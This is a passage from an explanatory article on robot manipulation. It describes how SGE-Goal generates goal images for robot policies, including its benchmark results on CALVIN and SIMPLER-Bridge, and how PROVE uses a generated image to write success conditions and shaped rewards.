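2. A fine-tuned image editor predicts a second mask, which marks where the object should end up.
3. Another fine-tuned editor draws the goal image using the current view, the instruction and both masks.

The second mask supplies what a single object mask leaves out. The masks also define where the picture may change. During training, an extra penalty applies to differences outside them:

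penalty = average of [ (goal image − current view) × (1 − combined mask) ]²

The combined mask is 1 in either marked region and 0 elsewhere, so the penalty applies only to changes outside the masks, such as a change to the blinds. This discourages unrequested edits but doesn't rule them out. Changes to the arm aren't penalized, because the masks in the training data include it.

Software extracts the training data from robot videos without human object labels. It measures how far each object moved, sorts the objects into two groups by that distance, and treats the group that moved more as part of the task. This rule can't distinguish an intended movement from an accidental bump, and it can also fail when nothing relevant moved far enough. In one video, the software missed a turning faucet, and in another it marked a stationary burner grate as having moved.

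### How useful the edited images were

Chatterjee and colleagues gave the same policies images from different editors. They tested the policies on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles blocks, drawers and other objects on a table, and on SIMPLER-Bridge, a simulator designed to predict how well policies do on real robots. The table gives success rates for two versions of SGE-Goal, for Google's general image editor Gemini 3 Pro Image, and for one of the open editors before fine-tuning. GR-MG, GHIL-Glue and Octo are robot policies, and GHIL-Glue was also the policy used on SIMPLER-Bridge.

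| Source of the goal image | CALVIN, GR-MG, one step | CALVIN, GR-MG, five steps | CALVIN, GHIL-Glue, one step | CALVIN, Octo, one step | SIMPLER-Bridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real view of the finished scene | 73.6% | Not tested | 39.0% | 36.2% | Not tested |
| SGE-Goal with FLUX.1 Kontext | 73.1% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 34.7% | 8.3% |
| SGE-Goal with FLUX.2 klein | 71.8% | 17.3% | 22.8% | 35.6% | 10.4% |
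| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 4.4% | 13.2% | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext without fine-tuning | 50.3% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 19.7% | 2.1% |

On single CALVIN steps, the better SGE-Goal images were almost as useful to GR-MG as real views of the finished scene. The gap between editors widened on longer tasks, partly because each generated image became the starting picture for the next edit. A mistake could therefore carry over into every later goal.

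A rough calculation supports this explanation. If success at each step were independent and equally likely, Gemini's 63.3% on one step would give about 10% on five, but it achieved 4.4%. The better version of SGE-Goal would fall from 73.1% to about 21%, but it achieved 30.9%. Steps differ in difficulty and success at one can affect the next, so this calculation doesn't measure accumulated errors directly. But it suggests that Gemini's disadvantage on long tasks was larger than repeating its one-step disadvantage would produce.

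The large lead on five-step tasks depends on the policy, though. With GHIL-Glue, every image source had a 0% success rate at that length. On SIMPLER-Bridge, Gemini came first, but with only 96 attempts per editor, it had 12 successes to the better SGE-Goal version's 10. SGE-Goal had also trained on data from CALVIN and the real robot recordings that SIMPLER-Bridge imitates, so the results don't show how it would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

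The correlation of about 0.9 between success and drawing the right object in the right final state comes from CALVIN. On SIMPLER-Bridge, Chatterjee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 for the right object but only 0.66 for the final state. Photorealism again had a correlation close to zero. These correlations are based on only nine editors on CALVIN and eight on SIMPLER-Bridge.

With FLUX.1 Kontext and GR-MG, removing the mask of the final position lowered success from 73.1% to 60.1% on one step and from 30.9% to 3.5% on five, largely as one would expect if the final state mattered. The researchers didn't test a version that kept both masks and dropped only the penalty for changes outside them, so it is unclear how much that penalty contributed.

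### When the edit includes something extra

An unrequested edit becomes part of the goal image, just as a block bumped by accident does when a person stages a goal photograph. In one failed SGE-Goal edit, the robot had picked up a blue block, and the editor drew a magenta block where the blue one had been. A policy that tried to match the whole image could never finish, because the magenta block didn't exist.

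A poor goal image can be worse than none. In these tests, GR-MG also received a written instruction. It succeeded in 59.0% of single steps with the instruction alone, but in only 50.3% when images from the untuned FLUX.1 Kontext were added. The policy evidently relied on the misleading images enough to lower its success rate, though the result doesn't show whether the problem was extra edits or a failure to make the requested ones.

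Direct evidence about extra edits is mixed. Chatterjee and colleagues counted several kinds of unrequested change made by each editor and measured how strongly the counts correlated with success. Across the three CALVIN policies and SIMPLER-Bridge, the strength of the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.87 for unrelated colour changes, 0.17 to 0.57 for objects that moved without being mentioned, and 0.08 to 0.49 for objects that disappeared. The published figures do not give the direction of these correlations. Extra edits are a clear risk for a policy that tries to match everything, but these policies did not respond to every kind of extra edit in the same way.

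Words may also make a policy stop using the image. The researchers trained the Octo policy on some tasks specified by goal images and others specified by instructions. The best and worst editors differed by 20 percentage points when the policy received only an image, but by only 4 when it also received an instruction, because the instruction was enough for most of what the policy could do. This protects the policy from bad edits, but the image may then not settle details the instruction leaves out.

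During training, the researchers applied separate random crops and colour changes to Octo's current view and goal image. If both images had been distorted in the same way, the policy could have learned the shortcut of matching the distortions, which wouldn't help when another system supplied the goal.

### Using the picture to write conditions

A generated image can also help specify success without serving as the target. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to write a short list of conditions, then checks the real outcome against the list. The image shows one way to complete the task, and the conditions are meant to allow others.

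A vision-language model writes success conditions from the instruction. It revises them using the robot's starting view and pictures of the target object, then again using a generated goal image. When the robot has finished, the same model receives the instruction, the conditions and images from the last second of the attempt, but not the generated image. It reports success only if it can confirm every condition.

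For example, the instruction "Turn on the toaster oven by setting the timer" first produced four conditions:

- The timer has a value above zero.
- The power light is on.
- The control is in the "on" position.
- The door is closed.

The model dropped the closed-door condition after receiving the starting scene, and the power-light condition after receiving the generated image. The two remaining conditions follow fairly directly from the instruction. This process removes conditions that overspecify the goal, but a faulty picture could also lead the model to drop one the person cares about.

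Lyu and colleagues compared the verdicts with human judgments on 6,500 simulated attempts at 65 household actions.

| Information used to write the conditions | Generated image also shown when judging | Agreement with people | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | No | 82.5% | 17.0% | 17.8% |
| Instruction, starting view, target object | No | 87.9% | 18.0% | 7.8% |
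| The same, plus a generated goal image | No | 96.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| The same, plus a generated goal image | Yes | 90.4% | 13.3% | 6.9% |

Giving the model the starting view mainly kept it from rejecting successes. Giving it the generated image greatly reduced both wrongly rejected successes and wrongly accepted failures, as long as the model used the image only to write the conditions. Showing the image again during judging undid much of the improvement.

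This is probably partly because a single picture makes other valid outcomes look wrong. That would explain why the model rejected more successes, but not why it also accepted more failures. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the picture distracts the model from the real outcome. The model may also sometimes have treated the finished task in the generated image as evidence that the robot had finished it, although the experiment doesn't test this.

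The simulator's own rules agreed with the human labels on 69.1% of attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger general model, agreed on 86.1% when it judged the final images from the instruction alone, and on 96.9% when it followed the PROVE procedure. A second person who relabelled 1,000 attempts agreed with the original labels on 95.4%. PROVE is therefore about as consistent with those labels as another person is, at least in this simulator. The researchers haven't tested it on real robots, and their prompts add some task-specific rules to the instruction.

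With the error rates in the third row, about 35% of the attempts PROVE accepts would be failures if the robot succeeded 10% of the time, and about 6% if it succeeded half the time. The same calculation gave 70% and 21% for the *Guardian* detector, but the two systems' error rates were measured on different tests.

### What the written conditions leave vague

PROVE allows at most four conditions and instructs the model not to infer numerical thresholds from images. A condition such as "the mug rests on the coaster" therefore leaves open how far the mug may hang over the edge, and the judging model has to decide when it sees the result. A fixed number would be more precise, but one guessed from a picture, such as three centimetres, might impose a limit the person never had in mind.

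PROVE's judgments still differed from the human labels in 206 cases, 160 of which were failures that it accepted. About three quarters of the 206 involved starting an appliance or closing something tightly, where success can depend on a brief light or a gap of a few millimetres. Written conditions don't help if the camera can't show whether they are met. The prompt also forbids conditions about history that the model can't observe, such as whether the robot rinsed the mug first.

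Lyu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, PROVE-Lite, to judge attempts quickly enough to provide rewards during training. It agreed with people on 91.2% of attempts. For each condition, it chooses a named state with a fixed penalty. A closed door has a penalty of 0, a door with a visible gap has 0.3, and an open door has 1. The reward is

*R* = 0.8*S* + 0.2*C*

where *S* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and *C* is 1 minus the weighted penalties. A robot that leaves a small gap gets 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and one that leaves the door wide open gets 0.

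On 15 simulated tasks, five rounds of training with this reward raised a policy's success rate from 50.2% to 56.6%, as measured by the full PROVE system. A reward based only on success or failure raised it to 54.6%, and one based on the simulator's rules raised it to 52.0%. Scoring the policies with the simulator's rules gave the same ranking, so the improvement isn't entirely due to PROVE scoring policies trained with a smaller version of itself.

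Giving partial credit requires further choices that neither the instruction nor the picture specifies. For an object meant to be inside a cabinet, the researchers give 70% of the weight to its position and 30% to whether it rests there stably. An object balanced across the cabinet's edge but safely supported earns a *C* of 0.58. Someone worried about dishes falling might prefer different weights. For a door, every visible gap gets the same penalty until the model classifies the door as open.
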